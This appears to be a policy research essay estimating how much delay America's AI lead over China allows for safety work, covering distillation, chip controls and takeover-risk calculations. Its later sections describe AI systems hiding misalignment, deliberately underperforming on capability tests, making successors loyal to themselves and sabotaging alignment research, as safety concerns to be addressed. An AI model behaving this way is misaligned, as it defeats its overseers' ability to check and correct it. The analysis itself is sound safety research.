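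Benchmark scores can also make a trailing developer look closer to the leader than it is. Many developers buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, a practice that Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes as an industry standard. GLM-5.3 itself is probably a narrower model than its American rivals, according to the article. Research cited by Stanford HAI suggests that a high place on the Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Stanford HAI also describes a review that found 42 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be invalid. Such errors make models harder to rank, as does saturation, when models score so high that a test can no longer tell them apart.

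An average also hides large differences between skills. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics, but CAISI found it closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5 in abstract reasoning, computer security and software. Kimi K3, by contrast, was at the frontier in coding but behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was also far behind on cyber attacks. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which covered computer security, biology or chemistry. Anyone worried about a particular weapon needs to know the lag in the skill it depends on, because the general index may overstate or understate that lag by months.

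A company's lead over its domestic rivals is much shorter. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 155.9 and 155.3 on Epoch's index. Two weeks later Google passed both with 156.6, and two weeks after that OpenAI retook the lead with 157.7. These differences are well within the margin of error, so it isn't clear that the lead changed hands. A company deciding alone whether to slow down may have a lead of only weeks, even if its country leads by half a year.

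### The same gap in a takeoff

On Epoch's index, the frontier has recently advanced about 15 points a year, so a lag of seven months is about 9 points (7 × 15/12 = 8.75). If everyone's progress doubled in speed, the same 9 points would be a lag of only 3.5 months. At ten times the speed, it would be about three weeks.

Converting points to months is imprecise because releases come in jumps. Epoch's open-weight figures pair an 8-point gap with a four-month lag, which would imply 24 points a year. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, a range of 11 points, or almost nine months of progress. The intervals for other recent models look similar, so some of that error probably affects leader and follower alike and cancels out in a comparison.

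A takeoff does not have to speed up both sides at once. The table starts from a seven-month lead and shows where the two sides stand seven months after the leader doubles its speed to 30 points a year. The last column gives the lead in time, which is the gap in points divided by the follower's pace at that moment.

| What the follower does | Gap in points | Lag looking back, in months | Lead looking forward, in months |
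|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up at the same time as the leader | 8.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Keeps its old speed | 17.5 | 7 | 14 |
| Speeds up on reaching the level at which the leader did | 17.5 | 7 | 7 |

If the leader speeds up and the follower does not, the lead doubles while the measured lag stays at seven months, so an analyst who tracks only the lag would miss the change. If both speed up, perhaps because the follower can use the same AI research tools, the lead halves even though the follower has not gained any points on the leader.

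The effect of faster AI development on the safety margin depends on how much safety work speeds up too. Suppose the safety work takes six months and the leader can use its whole lead as delay. With a lead of seven months, the margin is 7 − 6 = 1 month. If both sides double their speed but safety work still runs at human speed, the lead shrinks to 3.5 months and the margin becomes 3.5 − 6 = −2.5 months. If AI also halves the time needed for safety work, the margin is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 months. A lead that was sufficient before takeoff can therefore become too short even if nobody makes a mistake, unless safety work speeds up about as much as capabilities do.

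### Leads that people misjudged

Governments have sometimes feared that their rivals in a race were much closer than they were. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 that pointed to German work on uranium, and fear of a German bomb helped launch the Manhattan Project. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort. Almost everybody else stayed, and the United States tested its bomb in July 1945.

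In the late 1950s, American politicians and some intelligence analysts believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and it was clear that the United States was ahead. It still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Better information had removed the original reason for hurrying, but there were by then other reasons to continue the programme.

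In a December 2026 article for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recalls being told in Washington that the United States should get further ahead so that it would feel comfortable slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough. Qian concludes that how large a lead feels sufficient depends much more on perceived threats than on benchmarks. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours quotes him, but he did not say how long a lead would be enough.

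Much of the article reviews the strengths people cite as signs that China is catching up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian replies that China lacks advanced chips, and a slowdown at the American frontier would not supply them. People also point to well-known researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

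This criticism is strong against people who cannot say how long a lead would be enough, because they can always ask for a longer one. It is weaker against people who worry more about how widely China uses its models than about how good those models are.

It is also weaker against the fear that China has what Qian calls a "secret advantage", because secret progress happens. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, only weeks after the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date. German physicists held in Britain at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima because they had thought they were ahead. Outsiders could not have tested Mythos Preview during its six weeks inside Anthropic. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 surprised investors enough to set off a fall in American technology shares.

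Still, a hidden Chinese lead over the American frontier looks unlikely on present evidence. It would probably take a great many advanced chips, which are harder to hide than a new idea. Leading Chinese researchers also don't talk as if China were ahead. Early in 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. But Chinese executives have some reason to sound modest, since they want more chips and support, and people in a secret state project would not speak at conferences.

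An estimate of the US lead should include the probability that China has a hidden model better than its public ones. If Washington thinks China's best hidden model is probably one or two months ahead of its best public one, it should subtract those months from a lead of five to eight months and plan a delay that fits within the rest. A longer public lead gives more protection if the hidden advance is small, but the United States would do better to look for a large one, because it cannot know how much lead would be enough.

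## Estimating how much delay a lead allows

A country that knows the size of its lead still has to work out how long a slowdown the lead allows. If the follower keeps up its pace whatever the leader does, every month of delay shortens the lead by a month. But a follower that learns from the leader's models may slow down when the leader does, in which case the same lead allows a longer delay.

### The formula

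Suppose both sides were advancing at the same speed before the slowdown, so that the lead of L months was steady. Call that speed 1. The leader then drops to a fraction v of it, where v = 0 is a complete halt. A share d of the follower's progress depends on the leader's and slows down with it, while the rest continues as before. The follower's speed is now (1 − d) + dv. Subtracting the leader's speed gives the months of lead lost in each month of the slowdown:

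(1 − d) + dv − v = (1 − d)(1 − v)

Dividing L by this rate gives the time until the follower draws level. In each month of that time, the leader puts off 1 − v months of its own progress. Multiplying the two makes v cancel out:

allowed delay = L / (1 − d)

Tom's Hardware thought the gap with China might grow to nine months. If d is 0, a lead of that size shrinks by one month for every month the leader halts, so the allowed delay is 9 months. If d is 0.5, the lead shrinks by only half a month for every month of halt, and the allowed delay is 18 months. With the same d, a leader that went at half speed instead would stay ahead for 36 months. It would do 18 months' worth of work in that time, so it would also delay progress by 18 months.

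The formula assumes that the follower slows down as soon as the leader does. In practice, a leader that halts leaves its existing models on the market, and a follower nine months behind can keep learning from them until little is left to copy. In a simple model, the help from copying is proportional to the gap, so it halves when the gap halves. The allowed delay for a complete halt is then (L/d) × ln(1/(1 − d)). If the follower can copy at full strength until it draws level, the allowed delay does not depend on d.

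The table gives the allowed delay in months for a complete halt with a nine-month lead.

| Share that depends on the leader (d) | Help stops at once | Help fades as the gap closes | Help continues until the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 10.4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 12.5 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 36 | 16.6 | 9 |

If copying helps the follower less as the gap narrows, a mild slowdown is much safer than a halt. With d at 0.5 and the leader at 80 per cent of full speed, the lead would shrink from 9 months to 5.4 and stay there, because the follower's own work and copying together would then match the leader's pace. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

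### What Chinese developers gain from American models

Nobody has measured d. The most useful evidence is an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which ChinaTalk used in December 2026 to analyse how an American slowdown would affect China. The estimate starts from compute, the processing power available for training and running models. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on past gains in capability from compute, that alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI measures.

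These figures don't show that d is 0.5, because closing half the gap is not the same as supplying half the progress. But if the institute is right, they put the allowed delay between 6.5 and 13 months. If American developers halted and distillation stopped helping, Chinese developers would have to cover the full 13 months with their own compute, which is also what the formula gives for L = 6.5 and d = 0.5. If distilling existing American models kept helping as much as it does now until Chinese developers caught up, they would need only 6.5 months.

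Cutting off distillation should widen the lead towards 13 months. But Chinese developers would then depend less on American models, so d would fall and the allowed delay would still be about 13 months. Combining a 13-month lead with d = 0.5 would give 26 months, but that counts the same help twice. The cutoff does protect the leader against the low end of the range, because the follower can't keep copying during the halt.

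ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following. Developers that wait a few months can buy the same training data and practice environments much more cheaply and learn which research ideas worked. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disagrees, accepting that data from frontier models helps a new model start learning to reason but denying that this is the main source of Chinese progress. Saif Khan, an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. That agrees with the Institute for Progress, but Khan has written for the institute, so his figure may not be independent evidence.

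Anthropic's disclosures show at least that distillation happens on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that, according to Anthropic's February report, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with the company's models. In September Anthropic reported much larger campaigns, including one by Alibaba that 80,000 Hours puts at more than 151 million messages in three months.

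These numbers don't show how much the developers learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns disclosed in February very mixed and notes that outsiders can't see how much other use went undetected. The choice of targets is more informative. About 13 million of the 16 million messages came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, where a model carries out long programming tasks by itself. Alibaba also targeted software engineering. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is the skill China has copied most and the one in which it is closest to the United States, so d may well be higher for coding than for other skills. Coding skill also helps a model attack computers and build its own successor, so a slowdown would matter most in coding.

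Distillation has probably become more valuable as training methods have changed. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying out solutions and finding which succeed, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can copy the successful solutions without repeating the failed attempts. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's strongest model, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But a small model with a much stronger teacher has more to gain than a large model close to the frontier.

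### When the follower draws near

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for developers with little compute to keep up: finding better methods and data faster than their rivals, reproducing their rivals' innovations, and training on their rivals' models. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking, but catching up by copying could put them in a better position to overtake later.

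Some Chinese executives also worry about this. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass Claude. According to another report, he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. If others follow ByteDance, their progress may be slower at first, but it will depend less on the leader. If the American government planned a two-year slowdown using today's d, China's dependence could have fallen by the halfway point.

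The dependence also differs between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent start-ups distil because they lack data, whereas developers inside large technology groups can use data from the groups' other businesses. Part of its evidence was that Anthropic had not caught the large groups distilling, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of it. The argument about data may still hold, and it matters because the allowed delay ends when the first rival catches up. The relevant d is therefore that of the strongest independent competitor, which may be lower than the average.

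### Delaying development and delaying release

ChinaTalk's analysis compares two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what companies can use to develop models, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, companies keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before release.

The analysis concludes that limits on development would use up a sizeable part of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold advantage in compute (four doublings) is worth 13 months, or about 3.25 months per doubling. If American companies gave up half of the compute they use for frontier models, they would lose about 3.25 months, or half of a 6.5-month lead. They would lose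 this time only once, provided that compute on both sides kept growing as before. A halt, by contrast, would reduce the lead further every month it lasted. The effect of limits on automated research is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how much that research will speed up progress.

Longer testing before release would probably keep the true gap about the same, and might widen it. ChinaTalk's example assumes that following the United States is worth six months of progress to China. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Public scores, which leave out unreleased models, would understate the American lead even more than they do now.

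A company that delays only its releases uses up none of its allowed delay, because it keeps advancing in private. It can use the extra months for testing and for building defences against misuse by outsiders, but the delay doesn't postpone the danger that it loses control of a model its own staff are using. While testers examine one model, researchers may already be using it to build a stronger one. If alignment work needs 12 months before the next dangerous capability exists, delaying a release by 12 months doesn't provide that time.

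ChinaTalk argues that its findings support US regulation even without an agreement with China. That is reasonable for release delays and moderate limits on compute. It is much less certain for a halt, because the follower can copy the leader's existing models while the leader produces nothing new.

### Chip controls and their gaps

The American lead rests largely on compute, and US controls on chip exports, which began in 2022, are meant to preserve it. But 80,000 Hours expects American chips still to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Chinese companies have got them in several ways:

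- **Legal purchases.** The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, though Beijing told its companies to hold off. Chinese companies also bought more than a million graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just below the legal limits.
- **Smuggling.** Epoch AI counts allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (chips' worth of computing power, measured against an earlier Nvidia model) by the end of 2025. That is a quarter of what China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself.
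- **Renting abroad.** In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so that they could train a model on rented servers there.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rented chips. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), it covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to China-based companies. Some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and US officials will decide case by case.

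Remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips for another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. At 3.25 months for each doubling, losing all the remote compute would set China back by about 1.3 months, and losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to a little under three months. These are averages, and some companies would suffer much more. Moonshot relies heavily on overseas providers. If it loses them entirely, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer, according to insiders in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, however, are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. The strongest remaining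 rival determines how long America can delay, so Moonshot's difficulties may add little to that time.

Controls can work when governments enforce them. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. But enforcement has often come late. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises officials for taking months to act on warnings, and says controls impose costs without creating absolute barriers. It also explains that good Chinese models don't prove the controls have failed, because stopping one training run is harder than holding back a whole industry.

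The main objection is that controls push China to build its own supply, which shortens the lead in the long run. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that the new restrictions add to Beijing's incentive to develop advanced chips, and that Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. But Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that China has long wanted to make its own chips and would do so even if it could buy American ones. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy the H200 supports his view.

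China's own production is also still very small. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only about 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Even if Huawei quadrupled its output, it would make less than a tenth of the American total. China also struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable. The objection is therefore weak for a slowdown of a year or two, but stronger for one of five or ten years, because extra investment in factories has time to increase production.

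### How well limits on distillation hold

Limits on distillation probably affect developers sooner than limits on chips do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation mostly helps developers improve existing models between major releases, while computing limits affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious use. Anthropic says this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both companies are measuring their own defences, but there is some outside evidence. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The new chip rule could delay the release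 further, so the total delay won't show how much Z.ai depended on distillation.

Even if Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning, customers who use Claude for programming have to see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a rival can train on both. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. Chip controls also help limit distillation because, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out, doing it at large scale takes a lot of compute.

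The safeguards also cost money, perhaps about 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Hindustan Times. A company under pressure from a domestic competitor may not want to pay that for long, particularly if the competitor keeps selling access.

### Published research and stolen weights

Publishing research helps followers, but probably less than distillation does. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that the frontier companies in both countries already understand the general measurements behind AI progress, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance. They would be more careful about publishing new breakthroughs that Chinese developers don't yet understand. A leader can therefore let outsiders check its progress and safety work without giving away most of its lead.

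A follower that steals the leader's model weights can erase a lead of any length almost at once, though it may still lack the knowledge to build the next model. A 2024 RAND report on securing weights describes five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer that can stop criminals may still need much stronger security to stop a determined government.

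The risk of theft also grows with the length of the delay. If the chance of theft were 2 per cent each month, it would be about 17 per cent over 9 months and 30 per cent over 18. A leader that slows down because it trusts the formula's 18 months therefore needs better security than one that plans for 9. It needs even better security if it is holding back releases, because a thief could then get months of unreleased progress.

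### What safety measures cost

Most safety rules under discussion don't require a pause, and their direct cost is small. In his 2025 essay, Alexander looks at state laws such as California's SB 53, which require large developers to publish safety policies and test for dangerous capabilities. He guesses that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 per cent of training costs. He allows another 1 per cent for possible later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

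Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he thinks is worth one to two years. Rules that raised costs by 2 per cent would reduce the advantage to about 9.8-fold, which on his assumptions is a loss of three to six days. A 10 per cent increase would lose two to four weeks. These are rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor before such rules used up a lead of several months. Selling China advanced chips would matter far more. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress calculation that such sales would cut the American advantage in newly added compute to about twofold. If that became the overall ratio, the United States would lose 8 to 17 months.

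Some of these rules could even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, and location checks on chips would make them harder to smuggle.

The case for a long pause can't rely on this estimate. A 2 per cent cost shortens the lead by a few days, but a 12-month halt shortens it by up to 12 months, depending on how much the follower slows down. The compute advantage may also shrink during a pause of several years. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s, and accepts that concerns about losing the race would then be a relevant objection to rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially. He also notes that most people who want a pause want both countries to join it.

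## Estimating how much time alignment and testing need

The safety rules in Alexander's estimate would delay a leader by days or weeks, so even a small lead leaves time to follow them. Aligning systems much more capable than today's is a far bigger job, and estimates of the time needed range from months to decades. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) puts the allowed delay at about a year, roughly the time China would need to catch up if the United States halted. Anyone deciding whether to use that year needs some idea of how much safer it would make the outcome.

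### What researchers would do with the time

Developers can't easily tell whether alignment has worked. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty in a scenario about a fictional American company that leads the race. The company writes down how its model should behave and trains the model to follow the document, but afterwards it can only observe that the model seems to comply. A model that is honest in every test may have learned to value honesty or to be honest only about things that testers can check. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could in principle tell the two apart, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues thought it was not yet advanced enough.

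Much of the extra time would go into looking for hidden faults of this kind. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says a very capable model might realise it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer has to. Fixing visible faults one at a time, as OpenAI can after the Hugging Face attack, does not fix hidden ones. Models may also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous skills. AI Futures Project thinks testers can probably detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks, and by having AI auditors search the developer's research for signs that the developer trained the model to underperform.

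Developers also need time to fix the faults that testers find. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes safeguards that let a developer correct course after building a misaligned model. Correcting course takes more than slowing down. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself, AI Futures Project wants the company to withdraw the model and wait until good safeguards are ready.

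Other measures add time throughout development. A developer can avoid training a model to make its written reasoning look good, since that might teach it to hide what it is doing. It can also rule out long chains of reasoning that humans can't read, and use other AI systems to watch for rogue agents. Safer methods may be much less efficient. Kokotajlo compares them to seat belts, which make a car more expensive, and thinks nobody can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. He also expects developers to halt several times and to restart some training runs with a different design. The time required therefore includes many smaller delays as well as a block of research.

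### Time needed and time available

The shortest estimates come from plans in which a single company has to fit the work within its own lead. In *AI 2027*, the leader's rivals start 3 to 9 months behind, with China about six months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the leader slows down, resets its most advanced system at a crucial moment, and gets alignment right within months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), compares this ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, which the authors let work to show that success is possible in theory.

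In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts strategies by how much time political will can provide for safety work. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work, then quickly hands that work over to AI systems, even if the arrangements are makeshift. Plan D leaves safety to a small team with limited computing power in a mostly uninterested company, and Plan E involves almost no safety effort. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E.

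Amodei's extra year or two is about as long as Plan B. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) recommends a much longer delay, with an agreement between the United States and China postponing superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, says in the interview that alignment will take more than three months, because most things do, and probably more than a year. He isn't sure that a decade would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research.

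These figures measure different things.

| Estimate | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Months | Time the story gives the leader |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2 to 9 months | Lead that a company could spend |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1 to 3 years | Lead that a government could secure |
| Amodei | 1 to 2 years | Time that could greatly reduce the risk |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | About 10 years | Delay under an agreement with China |
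| Kokotajlo, research by humans alone | Probably more than 10 years | Time that alignment needs |

Only the last row is an estimate of the time alignment needs. Plan C isn't evidence that a lead of 2 to 9 months is enough, because people who plan for such a lead don't claim it is. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a detailed plan for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. The plan describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows its advice. The argument for following it is that companies without such a plan would probably do worse.

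### Danger from having a system and danger from improving it

Extra time helps only if it removes more danger than it adds. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes *state risk*, which comes from being in a certain situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts, from *step risk*, which comes from making a particular transition and depends much less on how long the transition takes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to takeoff. The state risk is that a system already in use escapes control, and the step risk is that training produces a stronger system with unknown properties.

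During a pause, nobody trains a stronger system, so step risk stops, but state risk continues because people keep using the existing systems. When the pause ends, developers still have to take the steps they put off. Anything researchers have learned in the meantime makes every later step and system safer. If they have learned nothing, the steps are as dangerous as before, and the pause has only added months of state risk. A pause therefore works best when most of the danger lies in the steps ahead, existing systems are fairly safe, and researchers learn quickly.

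### Months of delay and the chance of catastrophe

AI Futures Project gives two numbers "for the sake of example" that allow a rough calculation. Both are chances of an irreversible AI takeover. The chance would be 75 per cent in a full-speed takeoff, which would take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. It would fall to around 40 per cent, with the United States still ahead of China, if the government limited the risk each company may run. Outside assessors would judge that risk from the company's *safety case*, a documented argument that its systems are safe enough to train or use.

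Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction. To see what that implies for other lengths of time, it helps to convert each probability P into a cumulative hazard H, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff:

H = −ln(1 − P)

A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and 40 per cent to 0.51. If 12 months of safety work reduce 1.39 to 0.51 at a steady rate, each month removes about 8 per cent of the hazard that remains. After m months of added work:

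H = 1.39 × 0.92^m

The table converts the results back into probabilities of catastrophe. The third column assumes that the probability never falls below 15 per cent, however long the delay. The fourth starts from a 25 per cent risk at full speed, which Gan uses as a lower-risk case.

| Months of added safety work | From 75%, steady rate | From 75%, never below 15% | From 25%, steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
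| 0 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 66% | 65% | 20% |
| 7 | 54% | 53% | 15% |
| 12 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 18 | 27% | 29% | 6% |
| 24 | 17% | 23% | 4% |
| 36 | 7% | 17% | 1% |

The third column is included because a steady rate gives absurd results over long periods. It would put the risk after ten years below 0.01 per cent, while Greenblatt's figure for Plan A is 7 per cent and Kokotajlo's, which may cover more than AI takeover, is about 15 per cent. The first two sets of figures differ very little for delays of up to 18 months.

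All of these numbers rest on judgements. Nobody has measured the 75 per cent or the 40 per cent, and AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. It also does not link the 40 per cent to 12 months. It converts the 40 per cent into an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies, which fits a takeoff of 18 months better than one of 30. The 40 per cent may therefore not include an extra year, and part of the improvement would come from working more safely at each stage. In that case, 12 more months of work could achieve more or less than the table shows, depending on how the companies used them.

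The table is still useful for showing that the time required depends on how much risk people will accept. From a starting risk of 75 per cent, reaching 20 per cent takes about 22 months, 10 per cent takes 31, and 1 per cent takes almost five years. If the allowed delay is 12 months and the target is 10 per cent, the safety margin is 12 − 31 = −19 months. From a starting risk of 25 per cent, reaching the same target takes about 12 months, so the margin is about zero. Two people who agree on the lead and on how fast research reduces the danger can still disagree about whether the lead is large enough.

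The available months are still valuable when the margin is negative. In the earlier comparison of racing and slowing, reducing the leader's own risk from 75 to 40 per cent would justify up to a 58 per cent chance of losing the lead, even if a rival's win were as bad as a catastrophe. The leader would have little to lose by slowing, because racing would give it only a 25 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

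### When to spend the months

The calculation leaves out the danger during the pause. In Gan's model this adds only about 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, because the pause comes at the start of takeoff, when systems are weakest. A full-speed takeoff gets halfway up the capability scale after about 15 months, and on Gan's figures, systems in use at that point carry a hazard of about 5 per cent a month. The same 12-month pause there would add about 0.40 to the cumulative hazard, and the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 67 per cent instead of 40.

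AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks that the months are worth more late in takeoff, because the next steps are more dangerous then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment research. Gan leaves out this help by assuming that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. By his figures, a pause at the halfway point would do as well as one at the start only if research went about four times as fast during the later pause. That is plausible if AI systems can do most of the work, but not if people still have to do the difficult parts.

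The AI 2040 roadmap has the leader continue until its AI systems are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, and then pause. The company would use most of the lead it has at that point to make the systems trustworthy. It would then hand over to them the management of further development, including strategic decisions. This assumes that developers can control the systems until then with monitoring and restrictions. If they can't, the roadmap considers stopping earlier, although it would accept some risk of losing control to have more time later.

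They would also slow down earlier if the leader's security is poor and China's progress comes mostly from stolen models and methods, because a slowdown then uses up little of the lead.

The company can't use all of its allowed delay before the handover, because the AI systems that take over need time to make their own successors safe while competitors are catching up. If a company with 12 months of allowed delay kept 3 for this, it would have 9 for its own safety work. At the steady rate in the table, 9 months of work would reduce a 75 per cent risk to about 48 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after the full 12 months.

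### Whether AI can shorten the work

Some safety research needs a lot of computing power as well as time. Gan assumes that a developer at full speed gives safety research 5 per cent of its computing power. He also assumes that half of the learning needs no computing power set aside for it, while the speed of the other half grows with the square root of the share. Raising the share from 5 to 25 per cent would then make learning about 1.6 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √5), so a leader could do 12 months of safety work in about seven and a half. The square root is a guess, but a company with a short lead can probably make up for some of the missing time by moving resources from capabilities to safety.

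Researchers also need the right models to study. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, that the models of the time were too weak to be worth studying, may apply again. If misaligned systems start hiding their intentions only at some higher level of capability, research done before then may miss the problem. Delaying development also delays the models researchers most need, which is another argument for saving some of the months.

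The largest possible gain would come from AI systems that do alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. Even this very optimistic case takes longer than any lead estimated for 2026. It also requires that the AI researchers already be aligned and not deceive the people they work for, which is a large part of the problem they are supposed to solve.

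Developers might get useful work out of systems they don't fully trust by checking everything those systems produce. The roadmap predicts that this checking will become the bottleneck. When a task is mainly conceptual, people have to understand an argument before they can rely on it, and a smarter system doesn't help if it has to wait for them. Suppose a project would take 12 months, of which 4 are checking that only humans can do. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 months, and speeding up the AI's part further could never bring the total below 4.

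As noted earlier, a lead in months shrinks during takeoff unless safety work speeds up as much as capabilities do. AI will probably speed up alignment research less, because capability researchers can often see from a test score whether an idea has worked, while alignment researchers may have no comparable test for a fault that a model is hiding. AI Futures Project also warns that sufficiently capable models could sabotage the research and align the next model to themselves. It suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. This would postpone the danger but also give up some of the models' help with research.

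### Why some think no lead is enough

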